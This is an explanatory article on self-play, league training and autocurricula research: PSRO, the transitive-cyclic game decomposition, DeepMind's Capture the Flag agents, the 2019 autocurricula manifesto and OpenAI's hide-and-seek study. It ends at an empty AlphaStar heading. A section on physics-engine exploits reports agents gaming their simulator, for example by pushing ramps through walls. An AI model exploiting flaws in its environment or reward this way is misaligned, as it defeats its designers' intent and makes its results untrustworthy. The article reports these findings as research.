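# Autocurricula, league training and open-endedness research at DeepMind

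## Self-play and its cycles before 2019

Self-play is a machine-learning method in which a program improves at a game by playing against present or past copies of itself. Its opponent improves as it does, so nobody has to design the next challenge. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that belongs to Google, used self-play to build its best-known Go and chess programs. Its researchers then asked whether groups of learning agents could keep setting one another new problems, in games with many players, in generated worlds and eventually outside games. In 2019 four of them named such a self-generated sequence of challenges an "autocurriculum". Two related lines of work are league training, in which a population of agents supplies the opponents, and open-endedness, the study of systems that keep producing new things instead of settling on one solution.

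*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the principle with a one-player version of Go. The player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a row of stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. When a second player adds a white stone after each black one, White's stones block Black's walls, Black looks for ways around them, and White responds in turn. People have played this two-player game for millennia.

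Most of the research uses reinforcement learning. An agent, a program that acts in an environment, tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more. The lone Go player could learn this way from a reward of one point per enclosed intersection. Learning changes the agent's policy, the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. A crude policy would be "play on the edge if the edge is free", but the rule is usually a neural network. A curriculum is a sequence of tasks in an order that helps learning. For example, a chess teacher might start pupils on endings with three pieces.

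The rest of the vocabulary comes from game theory. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, whatever one player wins the other loses. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both keep left are in a Nash equilibrium, because either would do worse by swerving right alone.

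### From checkers to AlphaZero

Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of board features that might matter, but not their weights. In one procedure, two versions of the program played each other. Version A adjusted the weights in its evaluation formula after every move, while version B kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If A won, B took over A's weights; if not, A received a random change and tried again. Good amateurs called the program "tricky but beatable". Years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described a much stronger version that still could not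 outplay masters.

Samuel's ratchet relies on the assumption that a version which beats its predecessor is a better player. This assumption caused most of the later trouble, but for a long time it did little visible harm. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program developed at IBM by a team led by Gerald Tesauro, also learnt by self-play, and Leibo and colleagues credit it as the first program to compete with human experts at the game. Tesauro called games "a nice, convenient test domain" in IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*.

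Biologists had meanwhile described a similar process in nature. In 1979, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs wrote about arms races between species, in which faster predators favour faster prey, which in turn favour faster predators. Researchers in artificial life, the attempt to reproduce evolution inside computers, built such races themselves. In 1990, W. Daniel Hillis evolved sorting procedures together with a population of test cases, which he called "parasites", that did well when they made the sorters fail. A few years later, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control systems of simulated block creatures that competed over a cube.

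DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) and AlphaZero (2018) made self-play famous. Both start with a poor estimate of which moves are good and who is winning. A tree search uses that estimate to look ahead and picks better moves than the estimate alone would. The resulting games train a better estimate, which in turn improves the search. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences of human Go, and later dropped some of them for variations of its own. AlphaZero similarly adopted and later abandoned favourite chess openings. Leibo and colleagues take this as evidence that a learner may forget things without harm, presumably because the discarded moves were inferior. But they also mention work by Karl Tuyls and others that found cycles of who beats whom among versions of AlphaGo and the older program Zen, so even Go programs cannot always be ranked simply from weakest to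 strongest.

### Rock-paper-scissors, round by round

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple game in which self-play goes wrong. It is the standard example of a non-transitive game, one in which A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Suppose a learner starts with the policy "always rock" and, in each round, learns the best response to its previous version. It switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Its win rate against its previous version is always 100 per cent, yet after three rounds it is back where it started.

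Larger games can produce the same cycle through forgetting. If a new policy has forgotten how to counter an old trick, the trick works again, and an agent from many generations back may defeat the newest one. Leibo and colleagues observe that successful self-play programs therefore generally train against a large and varied set of earlier policies as well as the latest one.

Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, applies this idea in full by having the learner reply to the average of all past opponents. If the record contains one game of rock, the best reply is paper. Paper is still best against one rock and one paper, because it beats the rock and draws with the paper. The record then contains one rock and two papers, against which paper and scissors do equally well. If the learner switches to the next option at each tie, it plays scissors three times, rock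 three times and paper three times, then repeats the cycle. After 12 rounds the record contains 4 rocks, 5 papers and 3 scissors. After 120 rounds the numbers are 40, 41 and 39.

The latest move still goes in circles, but the average closes in on one third each, and that mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium. Against it every choice wins, draws and loses equally often, so nobody gains by changing. The catch for anyone who trains neural networks is that the whole record is the solution. The last policy alone is as easy to beat as ever. (DeepMind's StarCraft program of 2019 would use a weighted variant, prioritised fictitious self-play, which picks past opponents according to how often the learner beats them.)

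### Double oracle and Policy Space Response Oracles

Averaging over all old opponents is wasteful when most of them were weak. The double oracle method, which H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues published in 2003, keeps the old strategies but calculates how much weight to give each one. It solves a small version of the game that contains only the strategies found so far, finds the best response to that solution in the full game, adds that response to the small game, and repeats.

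In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with only rock, the solution is rock and the best response is paper. Once paper is added, the solution is to always play paper, and the best response is scissors. Once scissors is added, the solution is to play each move one third of the time. No response gains anything against that mix, so the method stops. The first two steps are the same as in naive self-play, but the third differs because rock is still in the table when scissors is added.

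For two players the method always reaches an equilibrium in the end. In the worst case it must first list every strategy in the game, and rock-paper-scissors is exactly such a case. For a video game, where a strategy is a neural network and the number of possible strategies is practically endless, neither the list nor an exact best response is available. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the exact response with one that deep reinforcement learning approximates. They called the result Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO). It begins with a single policy per player, which acts at random, and repeats four steps:

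1. Fill in the payoff table. The policies play one another in simulation, and the table records the average scores.
2. Solve the table, that is, compute for each player a mixture over the policies found so far, for instance a Nash equilibrium of the table.
3. Train a best response. A new policy learns by playing against opponents drawn from the mixture. These opponents do not change while it learns, so any ordinary reinforcement learning method will do.
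4. Add the new policy to the population and go back to the table, where only its row and column are missing.

Step 2 leaves a choice open, and Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods differ only in how they make it.

| Mixture of opponents in step 2 | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All weight on the latest finished policy | Iterated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors |
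| Equal weight on every finished policy | Fictitious play |
| Nash equilibrium of the table, two players | Double oracle |
| All weight on the opponent that is still learning | Independent reinforcement learning |

They found none of these choices satisfactory for general use. Fictitious play does not take into account how good the old policies are. The equilibrium mixture may leave out whole regions of the game, and a policy that trains only against it will not have learned how to respond when an opponent goes there. They compromised by guaranteeing every policy in the population a minimum share of the training games.

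The table also takes a lot of computation and memory, because with K policies for each of n players it has K to the power n entries. With 20 policies each, three players already need 8,000. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built an approximation, Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, which trains a fixed number of levels in parallel. Each level is trained against a mixture of policies from its own level and those below, using slightly out-of-date copies. The algorithm estimates this mixture during training, so it doesn't have to store the full table.

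Their main experiment measured how much agents overfit to their training partners. Two agents played laser tag on a small grid map, each scoring a point for tagging the other. The researchers trained several such pairs, identical except for the random seed, and then swapped partners between pairs. On the smallest map, agents trained by plain independent learning collected 30.44 points in total with their own partner and 20.03 with a partner from another pair, a loss of 34 per cent. On the hardest of the three maps, the loss was 72 per cent. With ten levels of the hierarchy, these losses fell to 5.5 and 15 per cent. In two similar grid games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching destinations, there was hardly any loss, presumably because those tasks demand little coordination.

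The results in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, were more mixed. The researchers measured exploitability, which is how much an opponent trained specifically against a policy can gain from it. PSRO and its parallel form improved faster at first than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but then levelled off, and fictitious play ended up with the less exploitable policy. However, PSRO's policies won more against fixed opponents with weaknesses. Being hard to exploit and being good at exploiting others turned out to be different goals, and a training method has to balance them.

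Researchers still use PSRO as a framework. Two recent variants are *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses large language models to generate the policies.

### Transitive and cyclic games

Self-play worked very well in Go, but it cycles in rock-paper-scissors. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) described this difference precisely. In the paper, φ(v, w) is the advantage of agent v over agent w, for example v's chance of winning minus one half. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

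A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f and the advantage is simply the difference in ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In a transitive game, an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them. A game is cyclic if every agent's advantages average to zero across all possible opponents, so that wins against some mean losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game.

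To illustrate the split with three agents, suppose that A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 90 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. The advantages are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. Averaging each agent's advantages over all three agents, itself included, gives ratings of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. The differences between these ratings give predicted advantages of 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.2 for A over C. Subtracting these predictions from the actual advantages leaves a pure rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.3.

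Self-play on these three agents, under the rule that each new version must beat the last, moves a learner from C to B, from B to A, and from A back to C. The learner has won three matches in a row but is again the agent with the lowest rating. The first two steps were real progress, and the win rates along the way (90, 90 and 60 per cent) don't show that the third undid both. Beating the last version measures progress only in the transitive part of a game, because in the cyclic part a learner can keep beating its previous version without improving overall.

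Self-play is still useful in the transitive part because it gives the learner an opponent of its own strength, against which small improvements change the results. If only ratings mattered, the learner could in principle train against any fixed opponent, but in practice the chance of winning flattens out as the gap in skill grows, as it does in the Elo system that ranks chess players. Once the learner wins nearly every game, small improvements no longer change its results, so it has no signal to follow.

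Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a cyclic game that a computer can learn in small steps. In the disc game, an agent v is a point on a disc, and its advantage over another agent w is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁, the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v to w. Every agent beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so a learner that keeps beating its predecessor circles the disc clockwise indefinitely.

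Because there may be no best agent, the researchers proposed improving the population instead. They treated each agent's results against all the others as the coordinates of a point, and called the shape spanned by these points and their mixtures a gamescape. The gamescape is a line for a purely transitive game and a triangle for rock-paper-scissors. A second copy of scissors adds nothing because the triangle stays the same. On this view, learning means enlarging the gamescape.

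PSRO with a Nash mixture can get stuck here. In the disc game, the equilibrium is the point in the middle, which draws with every opponent. A population with one rock, one paper and one scissors already contains that point as a mixture. No response can beat it, so training stops even though stronger versions of all three remain undiscovered. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a variant, rectified Nash response, in which each useful agent trains only against opponents it already beats or ties. This pushes the agents apart. If each agent instead trained against the one that beats it, rock would become more like scissors and paper more like rock, and the differences between them would shrink.

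Balduzzi and colleagues compared the methods on two games about dividing limited resources. In Colonel Blotto, two players each distribute 10 coins over three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. The other game, differentiable Lotto, is a continuous relative of Blotto. With the same amount of training, the rectified method produced the strongest populations, and self-play came last. Part of that gap arose because the comparison used only the final agent from self-play but whole populations from the other methods. When the researchers kept all of self-play's past agents too, it remained last in Lotto but slightly outperformed both ordinary PSRO and fictitious play in Blotto. They chose small, highly cyclic games to show the problem and left more complex games to future work. They also warn that where every agent has some special flaw, the rectified method can fill the population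 with narrow specialists.

Later research has continued to use the decomposition. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends it to all two-player games, including games where the players share interests. *A-PSRO* (2023) repeats Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues' 2020 comparison of real games to a spinning top, with one dimension for skill and another for cycles. It notes that learning by small improvements often stalls in the cycles.

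### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a population of agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena, a commercial shooting game. Two teams of two try to carry the other side's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to theirs. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent saw only the screen from its own point of view, at 84 by 84 pixels, and could not communicate with its teammate outside the game. Nearly every game used a different, randomly generated map.

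Thirty agents learnt side by side, each playing about 450,000 games, which PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* compares to four years of play. For each game, the system picked one agent and then three others, strongly favouring players that the first agent had an even chance of beating. This made the outcome uncertain and therefore useful to learn from, and the variety of teammates and opponents kept agents from adapting to a single partner.

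Winning alone proved too rare a signal, because five minutes of play consist of 4,500 actions and the single result at the end does not show which of them helped. The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward, a table that assigned a value to each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team score. Within its lifetime, an agent learnt by reinforcement to collect this reward. An evolutionary process selected the rewards that led to victories. From time to time, the system compared pairs of agents by their estimated chance of winning, and the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, reward table and learning settings, with occasional random changes of 20 per cent up or down.

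Early in training the agents put a high value on picking up the enemy flag. Later that value fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. As the rewards changed, so did the agents' behaviour. They began following their teammates about midway through training, then mostly stopped, and defence of the home base became prominent towards the end. Human designers still drew up the list of 13 events, decided at the outset which were good and which were bad, and wrote the program that made the maps.

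Agents trained by plain self-play with a reward only for winning learnt nothing. With the game's standard points as the reward, they levelled off below strong human players, whom the full agents overtook. The full agents were trained in a population, but they also had a better memory and a network that worked at two speeds, so this comparison does not isolate the population's effect. A separate test, in which two copies of an agent fetched flags without opponents, partly separates these effects. Agents trained by self-play fetched 9 flags per match on average. Adding population training raised this to 14, adding evolved rewards to 23, and adding the two-speed network to 37. The test covers only navigation and teamwork, but in it the population accounted for the smallest of the three gains.

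Forty people with experience of such games then played in tournaments with and against the agents, in random teams and on maps new to both. On average, a pair of humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. Humans had a 5 per cent chance of beating two agents, and only when they had an agent as a teammate. The agents' speed was evidently an advantage, but it did not fully explain their success. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and 80 per cent of their tags hit, compared with 48 per cent for humans. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people did. For the version published in *Science*, *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the researchers trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong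 human players won 21 per cent of their games against these agents.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tested whether people could find a weakness in the agents' play if they had time to look for one. Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, played against a fixed pair of agents from the 2018 version. On randomly generated maps, the testers won only 25 per cent of games even after twelve hours of practice. On a single complicated map that the agents had not seen in training, the testers learned to win consistently after six hours. They studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, then coordinated their own runs to avoid them. The agents were no longer learning, so they kept taking the same routes.

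## The 2019 manifesto on autocurricula and its first large test

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents learned from one another, but only in a game that people had built, and teaching them anything else would have meant building another world. In March 2019, Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes, Marc Lanctot and Thore Graepel argued in their manifesto that this need for hand-built worlds was slowing AI research, and that groups of learners might remove it by creating problems for one another. The manifesto draws on evolutionary biology, economics and reinforcement learning, and reports no new experiments. Six months later OpenAI, a rival AI company, tried the idea on a large scale in a game of hide-and-seek.

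### The problem problem

Leibo and colleagues start from a definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. On this definition, an agent that learns alone can become only as clever as its environments require, so somebody has to keep supplying harder and more varied ones. Researchers had already built detailed 3D worlds in which agents learned to find their way through mazes, forage over rough ground and pass memory tests from psychology. But building such a world is slow work, much like designing a video game. The manifesto's name for this bottleneck is the "problem problem". (DeepMind's XLand project of 2021 would approach it from another side, with a program that generated tasks.)

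Evolution produced intelligence without a designer. In the manifesto, Leibo and colleagues explain this by arguing that living things form part of one another's environment, so when one species changes, others have something new to adapt to. For example, early photosynthesising organisms released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which allowed organisms that depend on oxygen to evolve. Human societies likewise keep changing their own rules, and people who fail to adapt fall behind. Because the argument covers species, computer programs and societies, Leibo and colleagues call anything that evolves or learns an "adaptive unit".

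### Choosing a strategy and learning to carry it out

Leibo and colleagues distinguish the strategic choice from the implementation policy, which carries out the choice as a sequence of elementary actions. In rock-paper-scissors, a player chooses paper and plays it in a single act, but in Capture the Flag, a team that decides to defend its base must still learn which of thousands of small movements amount to a good defence. An agent has to learn both what to choose and how to carry it out, and what it needs to learn depends on what the other players are doing.

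Suppose a guard can watch a door or patrol a corridor, and the intruder never comes. Both plans score 1, so the guard has no reason to get better at either. When the intruder starts coming through the corridor, patrolling still scores 1 but watching the door scores 0, so the guard has to learn to patrol. Once it patrols well, the intruder has a reason to learn another way in, which will give the guard something else to learn.

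In the manifesto, a "challenge" is a change in how well one policy does compared with others, and an autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges.

Evolution and reinforcement learning are both better at refining a behaviour than at finding it. A complex behaviour hardly ever appears by chance, and it is even less likely to appear if two agents have to discover it together. Learners also get stuck in local optima, which are policies that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would do much better.

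Programmers usually deal with this by making the agent explore. It sometimes tries actions that look inferior, or it earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. Either way, the agent gives up some reward now to look for more later. Leibo and colleagues describe a third way, "exploration by exploitation". The agent always does what currently seems best, but what seems best keeps changing because the other agents keep changing. The guard moves to the corridor because staying at the door no longer earns it reward, not because it is curious.

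### Challenges from rivals

An exogenous challenge comes from outside the adaptive unit, typically from a rival. The intruder's new route is one example, and so is every new strategy in self-play. In games with few strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect a sequence of these challenges to approach a Nash equilibrium, at which point nothing new happens. In Go and chess, which have a finite but enormous number of possible strategies, they find that self-play seems to keep producing innovations. They also cite a theory that human intelligence grew mainly because people had to manipulate one another to rise in a hierarchy.

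### Challenges from within a group

An endogenous challenge arises inside an adaptive unit when the interests of its parts conflict. A body depends on its cells not competing with one another, and cancer results when they do. In a bee or ant colony, the equivalent is a worker that lays its own eggs.

Human groups face the same difficulty in social dilemmas, where each person does better by acting selfishly but all would do better if nobody did. For example, ten herders might share a pasture where each extra cow earns its owner 3 but does 10 worth of damage to the grass, a loss all ten share equally. A herder gains 2 by adding a cow, but if all ten add one, each earns 3 and loses 10. A single herder who holds back makes almost no difference, so the group can solve the problem only if many members change their behaviour at once.

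One way to do that is an institution, by which Leibo and colleagues mean a system of rules, norms or beliefs. If the herders agree on a fine of 4 for every extra cow, adding one now costs its owner 2 and the dilemma is gone. But somebody has to count cows and collect fines, and every herder would rather leave that to the others. Economists and sociologists call this the second-order free-rider problem. The herders might hire a watchman, but then someone has to check that he does his job and takes no bribes. The manifesto calls this a "no-free-lunch" property of social dilemmas. Solving one creates another somewhere else, and the series may form an autocurriculum of growing scope.

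Other researchers had proposed ways for the chain to end, and Leibo and colleagues answer three of them:

- Punishment may be cheap. They accept this where breaches are easy to see, as with the use of farmland, but note that monitoring many shared resources is expensive.
- Many people may punish together, so that nobody bears much of the cost. They reply that coordination has a price too. Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared fisheries, pastures and similar resources found that communities invest in complex and fairly costly arrangements to make it work.
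- People who shirk may lose their good name in other dealings. This gives them a reason to fake a good reputation, and somebody then has to police reputations.

These replies show that each escape has a drawback, but not that the drawbacks stay large enough to matter. If a watchman's wages are a hundredth of what he saves, and checking on him costs a hundredth of his wages, the later dilemmas may be too small to drive any learning. The manifesto's open questions include how to state the no-free-lunch property formally and what experiments could refute it. In 2019 there was little evidence from learning agents. Leibo and colleagues pointed to "hints of emergent institutions", such as a 2018 simulation by Hughes and others in which some agents learned to punish those who took too much from a common resource.

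Competition between groups can also resolve conflicts within them. An ant colony whose members cooperate is more likely to beat neighbouring colonies, so competition between colonies favours cooperation among the ants in each one.

### Cycles, memory and two ratchets

An autocurriculum does not guarantee progress, since it can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will generate enough diversity to solve the problem problem, and answer "Perhaps not." They add that nothing in their mechanism is specific to humans. Every animal species has rivals, so the mechanism alone does not explain why only humans have walked on the moon.

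The manifesto proposes cultural memory as the answer. People remember and pass on what earlier generations found out, so a society doesn't have to lose an old solution when it finds a new one. The manifesto describes two feedback loops that might work as ratchets, in which challenges lead to innovations and some form of memory preserves them.

Exogenous challenges drive the first loop, cumulative culture. A growing population competes harder for food and land, and the pressure leads people to invent. Because humans are good at copying, a useful invention spreads and allows the population to grow further. A larger population is also less likely to lose knowledge. If only one craftsman on an island can build a boat, the skill may die with him. The loop can continue until the population reaches a limit that no invention can raise.

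The second loop, self-domestication, starts from endogenous challenges, which arise within the group. As a group grows, its members have more opportunities to break its norms, for instance through violence by young men. Small-scale societies often executed such men, which over many generations would have made aggressive temperaments rarer. Calmer people tolerate strangers better, which may have helped communication and eventually language to develop. Language makes it easier to agree on a punishment and to tell others who deserves it, so a society can maintain more institutions.

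Both loops are hypotheses about prehistory. The first has support from archaeology and mathematical models of cultural change. The second depends on a longer causal chain, from executions to genes to language, and any one of those links could be wrong. Leibo and colleagues leave open how to build either loop in a computer. Many self-play programs keep old policies as opponents, which is a crude form of memory, but the old policies don't pass anything on to newer ones.

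### Malthusian reinforcement learning

Three of the four researchers had already helped build a system in which success created the next challenge. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat et al., 2018) took the idea from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that when people become better off, their population grows until competition for resources uses up the gain.

The system consists of many copies of a game, called islands, and one or more species of agents. All members of a species share one neural network, which learns from the experience of every member on every island. Between episodes, the species redistributes its members. It has a weight wᵢ for each island i, and the weights determine μ(i), the probability that a given member will go to island i:

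μ(i) = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ).

After an episode, the algorithm calculates φ(i), the average reward that members of the species earned on island i. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that increases

Σᵢ μ(i) [φ(i) − η log μ(i)].

The term φ(i) draws the species towards islands where it did well. The term with η, a number the researchers set, keeps at least a few members on every island. For example, if 240 members start evenly split between two islands and do better on the first, the next split might be 132 to 108. The first island is now more crowded, and a policy that worked for 120 members may no longer work for 132. The researchers hold the total constant to keep the amount of computation fixed, so the species can grow on one island only by shrinking on others.

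To test whether crowding helps agents explore, the researchers invented a game called Clamity. Each player is a young clam that starts in the middle of a map and can swim. It can settle at any moment, and then it grows a shell and filters food but never moves again. An episode lasts 250 steps, so each step spent swimming leaves less time to feed. Rich patches of nutrients lie more than ten steps away, and the clam's view may not change for several steps on the way there. A lone learner learns that settling earlier is better than settling later, and ends up settling on the first step. This is a local optimum, because the best policy is to swim straight to a patch.

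With many clams, settling immediately stops working because shells that touch become unhealthy and filter nothing. The clams spread out to avoid one another, and some reach the patches. When the researchers then tested the agents alone, those that had trained on crowded islands consistently swam to the patches. Agents that had trained alone always settled immediately, and adding a curiosity bonus led them to the patches only occasionally.

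Crowding seems to have been the main reason agents found the patches. Agents from islands with a fixed population of 32 also found them, though less consistently, and later went back to settling immediately. Leibo and colleagues had also designed Clamity so that moving away from the others meant moving towards the food. In a game where the best spot was in the middle, crowding would have pushed agents away from it.

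In a second game, Allelopathy, agents eat two types of shrub, and each type suppresses the growth of the other nearby. An agent's reward rises with each shrub of the same type it eats in a row and drops back to the lowest level when it switches. Specialists in different types therefore help one another, because each clears the shrubs that suppress the other's food. The researchers compared a single species of 960 agents with four species of 240 each. The four species earned more, in total and per agent. Each could learn to specialize in one type of shrub, while the single species' network had to learn both specialties and work out which agents should take up each.

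Allelopathy extends the idea beyond zero-sum games, but it has no rules or enforcers. It does not involve the manifesto's sequence, in which a dilemma leads to an institution and the institution leads to free-riding.

### OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used the manifesto's term in its title. Its agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated 3D arena with boxes, ramps and movable walls. The arena also had rooms that stayed fixed during a game but changed at random between games. Each team had one to three members. A game lasted 240 moves, and the seekers had to stay still for the first 96 while the hiders prepared.

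Agents moved by applying forces to themselves. They could grab and drag objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The program gave each agent information about the objects in front of it and in its line of sight, so agents did not have to interpret pixels.

The hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward during the preparation phase, and they were penalized for straying too far from the play area. The scoring did not directly reward the use of boxes or ramps, but agents learned to use them in six stages. The counts below come from Packt Hub, a technology site, except for the last stage, where they come from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

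| Stage | New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and walls | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push ramps against the shelters and climb in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
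| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building their shelter | About 458 million |

Each stage is an exogenous challenge of the kind that the manifesto describes. As long as hiders merely ran away, a seeker had no use for a ramp. A closed shelter made chasing useless and gave ramps a value. The seekers then had to learn how to carry out the new strategy, which meant finding a ramp, pushing it against the right wall, climbing it and jumping in. Leibo told Quanta Magazine that he saw the experiment as another example of the manifesto's idea. (He had also commented on the study before it came out.)

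The hiders' skills also accumulated. In the sixth stage they still built shelters, and they now also locked objects as a precaution. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, each new move replaces the last. The agents kept their earlier skills without anything like the cultural memory described in the manifesto, perhaps because shelters remained useful at every later stage.

In *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, Benson reports that the agents played nearly 500 million games in five days, with about 4,000 running at a time. Their progress also depended on the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update of the network. OpenAI found that agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached the fourth stage within the number of games allowed, while those trained with batches of 32,000 or more did. Above that threshold, larger batches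 reduced the time needed to reach the stage but hardly changed the number of games.

After the fourth stage, the researchers suspected that the agents had run out of new strategies, but a fifth stage emerged some 270 million games later. A long period without new strategies is therefore poor evidence that an autocurriculum has ended. Still, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their environment allows only a limited range of strategies. The hiders' last strategy left the seekers without usable ramps or boxes, and the researchers reported no seventh stage.

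### Competition compared with curiosity

The manifesto claims that rivals can drive exploration without a bonus for novelty. OpenAI tested this by training other agents in the hide-and-seek world without a game to win, rewarding them for bringing about situations they had rarely met before. When the count of past situations included only box positions, the agents learned to move boxes to new places. When it included everything a hide-and-seek agent could observe, they interacted with objects less and less meaningfully. The researchers describe the movements as "seemingly undirected", whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

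This supports the manifesto, as the clam game did, though the comparison is partly a matter of taste because the researchers judged behaviour by how easily people could make sense of it. People readily understand hiding behind a wall, but an agent that moves boxes into new arrangements is also doing what it is rewarded for. The experiment gives good reason to prefer competition as a source of skills that look useful to humans, but weaker reason to think that competition leads to more exploration.

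### Exploits of the physics engine

The agents also used their environment in ways its designers had not intended. In the fifth stage they rode on boxes, which the researchers called "box surfing". This worked because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, so an agent standing on a box could grab the box and push itself along, moving the box too. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected this.

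Packt Hub lists three further exploits. Before the researchers added the penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and kept running with it. Hiders also learned to get rid of ramps; according to Benson, they pushed them through the outer walls at certain angles. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle sent them upwards. When OpenAI announced the study, it said that agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics", as quoted by The Sociable.

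The agents found the exploits the same way they found shelters. Their reward depended on who could see whom, so pushing a ramp through a wall worked at least as well as locking it. The researchers counted locking a ramp as tool use but pushing one through a wall as a simulator fault. Box surfing fell between the two, and the last two of the six stages depend on it.

Competition therefore solved only part of the problem problem. Nobody had to design lessons on using ramps or building shelters, but people still had to build the arena, choose objects useful for hiding, make them lockable and penalize hiders for running off. OpenAI concedes that "Building environments is not easy" and that agents often exploit them in unintended ways. An environment for learning other skills would need the same careful design.

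Hide-and-seek also tests only the part of the manifesto that deals with rivals. Because teammates shared every reward, a hider could not gain at another hider's expense, so the agents faced no social dilemma and needed no institution to resolve one. They also had no way to teach a later generation, which the cumulative culture loop requires. The manifesto's claims about free-riders, watchmen and self-domestication therefore remained untested.

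### Transfer to other tasks

Baker and colleagues used five tests in the same kind of simulated world to check whether agents that had learned to build a shelter would learn other building tasks quickly. In one test, agents had to keep count of objects that moved out of sight. In another, they had to lock a box and return to where they had started, and in a third, they had to lock several boxes in the right order. The last two were construction tasks, in which agents had to place boxes on marked spots or build a shelter around an object.

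The researchers trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each of five tests and compared them with two others, one previously trained to explore for novelty and one with no previous training. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and reached higher final scores on three tests, which were returning after locking a box, locking in order and placing boxes on marks, though OpenAI describes the gain as modest. They had no such advantage at counting or, more surprisingly, at building a shelter, the task most similar to the hundreds of millions of games they had already played.

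OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' skills were "entangled". An agent could move boxes precisely when seekers were around, but it could not use that skill in another setting without a lot of new training. If so, the autocurriculum had produced a series of good hide-and-seek strategies but little that the agent could use elsewhere. This is a serious problem for the manifesto, which defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to many environments. The researchers expected more varied worlds to help, because agents would have to use the same skill in several contexts.

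Outside experts raised similar doubts. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked in Quanta Magazine whether the goal of such work is to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them the ability of humans and higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems. Wojciech Jaśkowski, of the Swiss company Nnaisense, saw no groundbreaking methods in the study and did not find its results surprising after AI's successes in the competitive video games StarCraft and Dota. Igor Mordatch, who co-wrote the study, replied that the hide-and-seek agents had gone beyond learning to win and taught themselves to make tools.

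*AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek with agents that already have general knowledge from earlier training. One hider plays one seeker, and both see the arena through images that a neural network generates. After playing, they reason about what happened and revise a written playbook. They arrive at strategies much like those of 2019 without starting from random movement. The experiment does not separate what they learned by competing with each other from what they already knew about ramps, boxes and hiding.

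## The AlphaStar league, 2019

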